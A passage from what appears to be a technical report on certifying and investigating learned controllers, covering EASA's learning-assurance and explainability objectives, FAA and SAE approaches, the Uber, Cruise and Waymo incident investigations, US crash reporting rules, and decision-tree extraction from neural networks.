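| 3B | The system alone | Taxis with nobody supervising | No |

At Level 1 a pilot decides on each action, so the network is a learned controller in a closed loop only from Level 2 upwards. In *EASA Closes In on First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to be for runway-overrun alerting and then for traffic detection. Both give information to a crew, so these approvals will teach authorities little about controllers.

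### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's substitute for traceability is learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to show that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements and also work on inputs it has not seen. EASA draws the process as a W, with one V for data and training and another for putting the finished model into the aircraft. In outline, the manufacturer has to:

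1. Define the operational design domain, such as the light, surfaces, speeds and weather in which the network will steer.
2. Collect data that represent those conditions, check their quality and labels, and keep separate sets for training and testing.
3. Train the model and document how, so that each version can be traced to its data and settings.
4. Verify the trained model's performance, stability and robustness, with a quantified limit on its error on new data.
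5. Convert the model for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. Verify the model in the complete system, and confirm that the tests covered the whole domain.

The first step, defining the domain, largely determines what engineers can find in the later ones. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers get no further guidance on how to write this definition, and proposes a table format for it. An engineer filling in such a table for the steering network would list rain and low sun, but would probably not think of the distance between the line and the nearest joint.

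Covering the domain with data is also hard. EASA suggests dividing the domain into cells and checking the density of data in each, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). Six conditions with ten ranges each give a million cells, and ten such conditions give ten billion. Checking the cells can still reveal gaps in the data, such as a lack of wet taxiways at dusk, but only for the conditions used to define the cells.

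The limit on error in step 4 is called a generalisation bound. One simple version applies to a finished model tested on $n$ independent images that played no part in its training. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the share of test images on which the network steers wrongly and $R$ is its true error rate on images of the same kind. With 10,000 images, a measured error of 0.5% and $\delta = 0.05$, the true rate is at most about 1.7%. But "of the same kind" is an important condition. If line and joint coincide in nearly all the test images too, the bound holds and the network still leaves the pavement at the older airport. The bound also applies to single images, whereas the drift builds up over many steering commands.

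*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests can establish correct behaviour over a large input space. Researchers have responded by proving properties of networks, starting with small ones that advise on collision avoidance. A proof would help here only if someone had specified that moving the joint must not move the aircraft.

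Learning assurance is more useful after something has gone wrong. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how documenting the whole process, from raw data to the installed model, lets engineers and auditors trace anomalies to their root causes. An engineer who suspected the joint could search the archived training images and find that almost none show it apart from the line. That would justify testing whether the joint caused the accident, though it would not prove that it did.

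### Two kinds of explainability

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. This is stricter than the ISO/IEC definition, which also accepts a mere justification. If a display read "following centreline" while the network followed the joint, the information would be understandable and relevant but not reliable, because it would misstate how the network produced its steering commands.

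Issue 2 separates operational explanations, which are for the crew or controller, from explanations for development and for use after operations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) treats development and post-operations explanations as separate types, with the latter serving governance and maintenance. The table paraphrases the main objectives, and its last column suggests evidence for the steering network.

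| Kind | What the applicant should do | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Development and post-operations | Identify who, apart from end users, needs explanations and what they need | A list that includes certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators |
| Development and post-operations | Choose and document explanation methods that meet those needs | Heatmaps, with tests showing where they mislead |
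| Development and post-operations | Give an indication of confidence, and monitor whether inputs and outputs stay within limits | Alarm rates inside and outside the operational design domain |
| Development and post-operations | Record the data needed to explain behaviour afterwards, and provide a way to retrieve them | A successful replay from recorded data |
| Operational | Decide which outputs need explaining, in how much detail and when | An analysis of what a pilot has time to read while taxiing |
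| Operational | Present explanations clearly, so that the user can judge whether an action is appropriate | Simulator trials with pilots |
| Operational | Ensure that each explanation is valid | Tests that change the named factor and check whether the steering follows |
| Operational | Warn of unsafe conditions and train users to respond | Procedures, and response times in trials |

The objectives cover Levels 1 and 2, and EASA scales its guidance by risk, so a minor function need not meet all of them. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention explainability methods such as producing heatmaps for vision systems, extracting rules from a network, and choosing a more readable design to begin with. Where full insight into a model is impossible, EASA expects additional safety measures to address the remaining risk.

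An indication of confidence is the easiest of these items to mistake for an explanation. The joint was sharp and clearly visible, so the steering network might have output 99% confidence as it steered the aircraft off the pavement. Its inputs might also have been within limits, since the airport and the weather were both inside the declared domain.

### Must anyone test an explanation against the model?

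The objective on validity is the closest that any of the four bodies of rules comes to such a requirement. It does not prescribe a test, however. An applicant could check that "following centreline" appears whenever the aircraft is on the centreline, and the false message would pass at nearly every airport. A more demanding test changes the line and the joint separately in a simulator:

| Change to the simulated taxiway | Movement of the aircraft's path if it follows the line | Actual movement |
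|---|---|---|
| Line and joint both moved 1 m left | 1 m left | 1 m left |
| Only the line moved 1 m left | 1 m left | 0.2 m left |
| Only the joint moved 1 m left | None | 0.8 m left |

Ordinary taxiways can test only the first row, where the network looks perfect. The other two rows show that the message is false. If the joint's effect grows in proportion to its distance from the line, a joint four metres to the right pulls the aircraft 3.2 metres off the line, which is too far if its outer wheels normally run three metres from the edge. The engineer should confirm this with a replay of the older airport, and should also run the simulation with a dry taxiway to test the manufacturer's claim about glare.

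The objectives for development and post-operations explainability address validity less directly. They require the applicant to identify and document methods, so the explanation given to certifiers and investigators may be held to a weaker standard than the message on the pilot's display. A manufacturer would do well to apply the stricter objective to both.

EASA's approach to software tools may help close this gap. In its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA proposed that an AI-based tool should need qualification, a formal demonstration that it can be trusted, if people rely on its output in safety-related work without independently verifying it. By the same reasoning, if the manufacturer used an AI-based tool to explain the steering network and cut back its tests because the tool's output indicated that the network followed the line, the manufacturer would have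 to qualify the tool or check that output. The principle has less effect if the explanation is only kept in the file and replaces no other evidence.

### Records for use after an event

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants recorded data to be used for monitoring safe use, continuous safety assessment by the applicant, and investigating accidents and incidents. EASA repeated the point about the NPA in *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, saying that organisations will have to "maintain traceable records" that support oversight and investigations.

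Aircraft already carry flight data recorders, but these store values such as speed, heading and control positions, and not normally the images a network receives. From these values, an investigator could tell that the steering command moved right, and perhaps rule out a fault in the nosewheel. To replay the command, the investigator would need the same materials as after a car crash, above all the camera frames. At ten two-megapixel frames a second and one byte per pixel, 15 minutes of taxiing would take up about 18 gigabytes, so storage is manageable. An applicant can show that its record is sufficient by replaying an ordinary taxi run from it before asking for approval.

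### What changed in the proposal

NPA 2025-07 turns the concept paper's objectives into numbered specifications and aligns them with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The only detailed public summary of the numbering is *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, on 120magl, a website for drone pilots. It lists operational explainability under DS.AI.170, on human-centred design, and links it to Article 13 of the Act. It lists compliance processes and documentation under DS.AI.040 and risk assessment under DS.AI.130.

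The main changes concern scope and arrangement:

- **Learning methods.** Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the earlier guidance as focused on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The proposal covers unsupervised learning as well, according to 120magl.
- **Criticality.** EASA first intended to keep learned components out of items at levels A and B. 120magl describes the proposal's exclusion as covering systems with "catastrophic failure potential", which would correspond to level A alone. EASA told Halldale only that it would limit criticality at first, so a manufacturer with a level B function should settle the point with EASA before designing anything.
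- **Ethics.** Slides by an EASA representative, Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show overreliance moving from the ethics objectives to human factors, and "interaction with AI" moving to explainability.

An applicant should also check whether a duty appears in a specification or in the "acceptable means of compliance" that accompany it. These means are not binding, so an applicant can propose another way to meet the specification. If the final rules put the requirement that explanations be valid among these means, an applicant could offer a different kind of evidence, such as pilot trials.

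### Responses, and what EASA published next

The consultation ran until February 2026. Pilots' and manufacturers' groups read the proposal very differently, judging by their remarks to Halldale. The regulatory team at CAE, which makes flight simulators, described it as a technology-independent framework meant to ensure that AI systems meet safety expectations by design. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants human operators to remain the only decision-makers and cautioned against giving AI "even limited" operational authority where safety is critical. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions.

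The pilots' first objection would rule out Level 2, and with it every learned controller the proposal covers. Their second would rule out most large networks if it requires someone to understand the processing in full. A narrower version of the second objection is practical, because a manufacturer can make a network's inputs and outputs available after a failure and test what the network responds to, even if nobody can read its weights. The association itself asked that the way AI systems work be open to scrutiny when they fail.

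In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, as well as symbolic AI and Level 3. A blog post on its opening chapters, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that EASA now calls the operational domain a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers may be unable to trace an output to a rule, but they can establish that it occurred within the declared conditions. They could establish this for the steering network too, but it would not explain the network's output.

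The same post lists accident investigators among the readers of development explanations and describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert, while under delegated oversight, an independent system replaces the human monitor. No crew member is present to read an operational explanation at Level 3B, so the records and development explanations become much more important.

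### The joint standard and the FAA

SAE and EUROCAE's draft standard, ARP6983/ED-324, uses the same W-shaped process and idea of learning assurance as EASA. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects authorities to accept it as a means of compliance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the standard's first release will cover only levels C and D because the drafting group has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

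The standard's release has slipped repeatedly. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a public version. Bezzecchi and colleagues later gave mid-2026, and workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety applications, gave the end of 2026. EASA has worried that the standard will arrive too late to support its rulemaking.

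Under the standard, the existing software and hardware standards apply unchanged once the model is trained. Engineers can trace every line of the program that runs the steering network to a requirement, but those lines only multiply and add numbers, so the trace would not explain why the aircraft followed the joint. Learning assurance has to supply what is missing, mostly with evidence about data, training and tests.

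The FAA has started with individual projects. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, under its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance the FAA keeps existing certification methods wherever they work and begins with less critical functions. It also rejects treating AI as a person, so that designers and developers remain accountable. Certification will require evidence that AI decisions trace to requirements and that humans can either understand or oversee them. A pilot with an effective override might therefore be enough, without any explanation of the AI's decisions.

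Collins Aerospace tested this approach with a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is level D, and the pilot makes every decision. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended use, its training data and process, and its test results. The two then agreed on a means of compliance. The network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, so an engineer can check its answers against the algorithm's. The steering network has no such reference, so the Collins project is an imperfect model for it.

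The FAA's main objection to the joint standard is that it concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the finished model. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them:

- precision
- behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
- expected error
- confidence in the output
- sensitivity to changes in the input
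- completeness of the data

Explanation is not on this list, but sensitivity is close to what a faithful explanation needs. A sensitivity test that moves the joint and measures the aircraft's response would expose the false account without any explanation tool. For this failure, the FAA's emphasis is more useful than another document about training, provided someone chooses the right input to change. EASA requires more explanation, but its robustness tests overlap with the FAA's, so a manufacturer selling in both markets could run one set of tests and use the results for both authorities.

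### Functions the drafts leave out

NPA 2025-07 does not cover Level 3, so it has no specifications for an aircraft that taxis or flies without a person overseeing it. EASA also told Halldale that it will not permit continuous learning during operations. Models must learn offline, and updates must go through a controlled change process. The FAA likewise plans to begin with "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, and leave "learning" ones for later. Fixed weights make an investigator's work easier, as they do with cars.

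Reinforcement learning also remains outside the proposal, although the third issue of the concept paper explores it. Controllers are commonly trained this way, by trial and error in a simulator. The proposed specifications could therefore cover a steering network that learned by copying pilots but exclude one with the same task and number of weights that learned by trial and error. The excluded network may well be harder to explain, because no recorded pilot actions show what it was supposed to do.

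120magl lists two further exclusions: hybrid AI with a high safety impact, and AI verification tools whose output no person independently checks. An excluded function may still be legal, but its manufacturer would have to negotiate special conditions with EASA and could not rely on the new specifications to determine what evidence is enough.

The exclusions may matter little for some years. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects the first at Level 3B in 2050. If that forecast holds, later versions of these drafts will probably apply to the first learned controllers in airliners.

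### The four questions

A manufacturer does not have to name the cause of any particular action to get a learned function approved. But if a design deficiency causes a reportable failure, the EU's existing airworthiness rules require the holder of the design approval to investigate the reason for the deficiency and report the results to EASA. EASA might accept "the network misjudged the centreline in wet conditions" as a reason without pressing for more.

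The concept paper's objective on valid explanations requires some check of their validity, at least for those shown to the crew, but does not specify a method. The FAA's sensitivity requirement would mandate testing the model directly, though it does not call the result an explanation. Neither text yet binds manufacturers in general, but either authority can include such requirements in the terms for a single project.

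The aviation drafts are strongest on data. They combine operational records with control over each version of the model and its training data, which would give an investigator more than logs alone. Their weak point is the operational records, because the manufacturer decides what is "necessary" to explain the system's behaviour and may leave out the images.

If a wrong explanation leaves an unsafe design in service, EASA can order corrections to every aircraft of the type or suspend the certificate. The European Commission can also fine the certificate holder up to 4% of its annual turnover for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules. If a manufacturer wrongly blamed glare in good faith, EASA would more likely require another investigation the next time an aircraft left the pavement.

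## Finding the cause after a crash or an injury

Investigators have already examined why several automated driving systems failed. In the cases with a good public record, they relied on logs, simulations and ordinary engineering. They usually found which part of the system went wrong, but seldom what a network had learned.

### The procedure

An investigation has five steps, and the order matters because a careless early step can ruin a later one.

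1. Preserve the evidence. Archive the software version that was running, including any network weights, along with the raw sensor data, the messages between programs and any exchange with a remote operator. A company that can update its whole fleet in days can lose the version that failed just as quickly.
2. Rebuild the timeline. Put all the records on one clock, and check them against a second recorder if there is one.
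3. Replay the event unchanged, to confirm that the archived software behaves as it did on the day.
4. Change one factor at a time, in the scene or in the software, and see whether the failure disappears.
5. Separate faults of the model from faults of the surrounding system and of the organisation, since they need different repairs and different people have to make them.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

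On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated for 20 months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually full account.

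Uber gave the investigators data from the whole trip and, at their request, a playback of the sensor readings. Volvo's modules had separately recorded between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact, so the investigators could check Uber's figures for the car's motion against those recordings. They then built a timeline, shortened in this table.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | What the car did |
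|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, switching several times | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Held back from braking for one second |
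| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0 | | Hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's classification. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no direction of travel. The design also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber deliberately included a one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily.

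Uber initially said that the system relied on an attentive operator to step in. This was true, and the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The operator said she had been using the tablet that displayed the driving system. But the tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash, a camera showed her looking down for most of the last six seconds, and a streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on her account. The investigators still needed the timeline to explain why the software didn't brake.

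The video was also a poor guide to what a person could have seen. The woman appears in it only about two seconds before impact. When police re-enacted the scene under the same lighting, an officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a colleague in similar clothes from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

The recorded speeds allow a rough version of step 4. They imply that the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, and about 22 metres away when it recognised the emergency. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. The table assumes that she kept to the same path.

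| Change | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None | 39 mph |
| The car starts braking as hard as its limits allow, 1.2 seconds before impact | About 35 mph |
| The same, with braking that builds up four times as fast | About 23 mph |
| The software predicts her path correctly 2.6 seconds before impact, with the original braking limits | No impact: the car stops about 8 metres short |

Removing the one-second delay alone would have made little difference, even though it is the most shocking item in the timeline. The failure to predict her path mattered far more, which is a good reason to change each factor separately before deciding which one to blame.

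The companies ran more detailed simulations. Volvo tested its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic.

Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified the victim as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had changed several things at once, so the result shows that the changes worked in combination, but not which ones were necessary.

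The investigation went no further than the output of the classifier, which was presumably a trained network. The NTSB attributed the failure to recognise a pedestrian to a design that ignored jaywalking. That explains the wrong predictions better than it explains why the label kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. To explain the switching, someone would have had to rerun the old classifier on the recorded scans, perhaps with the bicycle removed or with the same woman on a crosswalk. The NTSB's account does not rely on saliency maps or similar methods.

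Investigators didn't need to go further to find useful repairs. Uber stopped discarding the tracking history, allowed for jaywalking, removed the delay, let the braking build up faster and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also brought back the second crew member it had removed from the car a few months before the crash. The NTSB traced much of the failure to the organisation. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, and supervisors seldom checked the videos of operators at work.

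### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), according to Smart Cities Dive, and then pulled over at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's first account left out the dragging. Cruise acknowledges that this was partly why California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. The company had met officials the morning after the crash. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise initially believed it had shown them the dragging on video, but later learned that streaming problems had hidden that part. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to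 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Its earlier reports had omitted it. In 2024 Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty for incomplete reporting and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with regulators, and an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Koopman (2024) based a study of the accident on their findings, and lists 109 pages from Quinn Emanuel and 86 pages, with redactions, from Exponent.

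Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The car then failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position (Carrier Management, 2024). As a result, it drove on when it should have made an emergency stop.

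These findings describe what the software registered about the scene, which engineers can compare with video and sensor logs. They do not explain why a learned detector that had tracked the woman correctly lost her when she was on the ground. To rank the three errors, an investigator would correct them one at a time in a replay. If the car stops when the impact location is corrected to the front, for example, the error about the car's own position may have mattered little.

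In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff. The missing fact had been in Cruise's own video from the first day, so the regulators needed the whole recording, and no explanation method would have helped them.

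### Waymo and the school buses, 2025–2026

In autumn 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo noticed that its driverless cars were passing stopped school buses more often. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives the company's timeline:

- **20 August:** Waymo issued a software release that changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September.
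- **22 September:** A car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then passed it before the stop arm had folded back.
- **October:** Engineers looking into the rising numbers identified a cause and wrote a fix.
- **5 to 17 November:** Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 affected cars.
- **10 December:** Waymo filed the recall. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Waymo's cars already had a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. After the August release, the new predictions sometimes caused the software to classify a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on. Neither the feature nor the new predictions would have caused this alone.

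Assuming that the prediction method was learned, this finding traced the cause closer to the learned part than the Tempe finding did. It identified the release and the component that had changed, but not why the new predictions were wrong around buses. The fix apparently didn't require knowing why. Waymo changed the car's priorities so that it no longer ranks getting out of the way above waiting for the bus, and made other improvements to the car's behaviour around buses.

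It was soon unclear whether the explanation covered every incident. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled buses better than human drivers did. But the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November. Because the installation took 12 days, some of those cars may still have been running the old software. An investigator would need to know exactly which version each car was running to tell whether an incident counts against the explanation.

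An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB's account, published in March, is preliminary and gives no probable cause.

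The incident looked like the earlier ones from outside. Retraining the prediction method would not have prevented it, but a correct answer from the worker probably would have. That suggests the cause lay in the wider system, including the wording of the question, what the worker could see and the car's reliance on a single answer.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars, because most of the known incidents had happened after the fix. The agency will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo's explanation may still be right about the incidents it was meant to cover, even if it doesn't explain the whole series.

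Two other Waymo recalls show that a repair can come before the cause is found, or cover several possible causes at once. On 20 April 2026 a car detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy that Waymo introduced the same day, which kept its cars off faster roads when those roads might flood. This was sensible because it works regardless of why the car failed to stop.

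The second recall followed 13 incidents in which cars entered construction zones on freeways, seven of them on one day in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the behaviour to giving other hazards too much priority "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. Replays could have been used to sort the incidents by cause. The remedy addressed both causes and also slowed the cars down, so its success or failure would be weak evidence of which cause mattered more.

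In November Waymo issued another recall over closed freeway lanes, days after California barred its cars from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recall covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). When a second recall follows a repair, an investigator should replay the earlier incidents on the repaired software before accepting the first explanation again, though the second recall doesn't prove that explanation wrong.

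### A recall of insulin-dosing software

The cause was much easier to find in Insulet's 2023 recall of the Android app for its Omnipod 5 insulin pump. The pump adjusts background insulin automatically, but the wearer requests extra doses for meals. The app's calculator for those doses could drop a decimal point if the wearer typed it first, so .5 units became 5. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class, and Insulet corrected the app.

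Anyone with the app could reproduce this fault by typing the same characters, and a programmer could then find the code responsible. The defect was in an input screen, not in the software that adjusts insulin automatically, so the case is no precedent for investigating a learned dosing rule. If the pump with the dinner-time rule gave an overdose, nothing unusual would appear on the screen, and investigators would need a replay to find the cause.

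### What US crash reports ask

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or advanced driver assistance system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. For automated driving, a company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It reports less serious crashes monthly, such as those where it expects more than $1,000 in property damage.

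The order requires companies to report "basic information" that lets NHTSA decide which crashes to follow up, according to the agency's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Companies must update certain fields if they learn more, including the severity of any injury, the vehicle's movement before the crash, the availability of data and a written narrative. None of these fields is specifically for the cause. A company can give the cause in the narrative, but the agency estimates that a whole report takes about two hours, including one hour of an engineer's time, which is too little to replay the crash.

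The public may see even less. Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that companies can claim confidentiality for the crash narrative, the software version and whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for. A researcher would need the software version to check whether crashes fell after an update.

The order also covers only crashes, so it did not require reports of the school bus incidents. NHTSA learned of the first from a media report, and the Austin school district documented many of the others.

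NHTSA asks about causes later, if it opens an investigation. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo filed its report under the order on 28 January, and NHTSA opened an investigation the same day (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). One aim was to find out whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time.

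In the school bus case, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to identify the causal factors and failure mechanisms, and to hand over its tests and simulations, including drafts. For each incident, Waymo had to supply video starting at least 30 seconds before the possible violation, the car's planned path, its predictions for other road users, and a "brief explanation" of the system's decision-making. Where the video did not make the behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo had to add views of whatever else had influenced the decision.

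NHTSA's demand that Waymo explain particular actions of its driving system is binding, and such demands are rare. A company that fails to answer fully faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA did not require Waymo to test its explanation by changing the factor it named as the cause, although the simulations Waymo had to hand over might include such a test.

### Would this work on a single network?

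Most of the procedure also works for an end-to-end network. Investigators can preserve the network, rebuild the timeline, and replay the event with or without changes to the scene. But they lose the record of intermediate results, which the Tempe investigation relied on heavily.

Suppose Uber's car had used an end-to-end network. The log would contain images of a woman with a bicycle and commands to keep driving, but no list of changing labels between them. An investigator who edited the replay might find that the car brakes for the same woman if she has no bicycle or is on a crosswalk. Either finding would identify a real cause. In the real car, however, the discarded tracking history was a specific design fault that programmers could repair. The usual repair for an end-to-end network is more training, which can change how it drives elsewhere, so the company would have to replay many uneventful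 drives as well as the crash.

Comparing releases, as Waymo's case suggests, would still work. If the August version passes the bus and the July version waits, something in the update changed the behaviour. Engineers could look for the cause by retraining the network with one change undone, but training is expensive and partly random, so they might need several runs before they could trust the difference. This difficulty justifies Japan's concern about root cause analysis for end-to-end systems.

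Explanation methods could be more useful here than in any of the cases above. By switching internal features on and off, an investigator might find that the network responds to a bus's flashing lights as if they were a signal to move aside. The investigator would still have to check this in a replay with the lights changed, but would at least know what to change.

### Who should investigate

Manufacturers can investigate much faster than the NTSB. Waymo installed a fix about six weeks after the first known school bus incident, while the NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash. Manufacturers also have the software, the simulator and the engineers who built both. Even the NTSB depended on Uber for the playback and on Uber and Volvo for the simulations. It was independent in that it chose the questions, checked one company's data against another's and published the answers.

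A company also decides how widely to look for a cause. Waymo's recall filings attribute the failures to software behaviour. In all three discussed here, the "Description of the cause" field is blank, although the field on the defect gives some account of the cause. Uber would have had little reason to publish that it had halved the crew of its test cars. Hiring outside investigators helps only partly. Quinn Emanuel sharply criticised Cruise's managers, but Smith points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that it wrote at length about Cruise's internal discussions and not at all about GM's.

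NHTSA can compel answers and seek recalls, but the explanation it receives still comes from the manufacturer. To get more from its requests, the agency could itself choose a few changes to the scene, ask the manufacturer to predict the results in writing, and only then have the manufacturer run the replays. That would take far less expertise than examining the network and would make a convenient explanation harder to defend.

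Companies have less to fear from cooperating with the NTSB, because it does not assign blame and parties cannot use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. But the NTSB is limited in a different way, since it can only recommend changes. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, lists several recommendations on automated vehicles for which the NTSB rated the government's response unacceptable, including two from the Tempe investigation.

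## Choosing between a readable controller, a runtime monitor and a fuller record

None of the four bodies of rules prescribes one kind of explanation, so a developer largely decides at the design stage how much anyone will learn from a failure. The developer can build a readable controller, add a simple monitor that overrides the learned part, prove specific properties of the network, or record enough data to replay a failure. A product can combine these options, but they differ in cost and in what they reveal.

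### A controller people can read

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, with an action at the end of each branch. In the insulin pump, one branch might lead to a large dose if glucose is rising quickly and it is after 5 p.m. Anyone who read that branch before the pump went on sale would find the dinner-time rule.

Trees are hard to train directly for control tasks. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, instead trained a network and then extracted a tree from it, using a method they called VIPER. It repeats four steps:

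1. Run the current controller (the network in the first round, the latest tree after that) and record the situations it meets.
2. Label each situation with the action the network would take, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample in which situations with more at stake appear more often.
4. Fit a tree to that sample.

At the end, the developer keeps the tree that does best in validation. Running the tree itself adds the situations that its own mistakes lead to. The weight in step 3 is

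$$\tilde{\ell}(s)=V^{*}(s)-\min_{a}Q^{*}(s,a)$$

where $V^{*}(s)$ is the reward expected if the network acts from situation $s$ onwards, and $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the reward expected if the controller takes action $a$ first and the network then takes over. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible action. It is large when one wrong move loses the game and near zero when any move will do.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
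|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 (perfect) | 200 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (perfect) | 21 |
| Making a simulated "half-cheetah" run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

An older method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same Pong score. VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

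Newer results are mixed. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees limited to a size of 1,024 matched their networks on several simple tasks, but scored 5,023 against the networks' 8,898 on the half-cheetah and 1,815 against 3,917 on a walking robot. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control* (2025) used trees with only 3 to 31 decision nodes. Given enough nodes, trees that added nodes only where more detail was needed came closer to the network than full trees of the same size.

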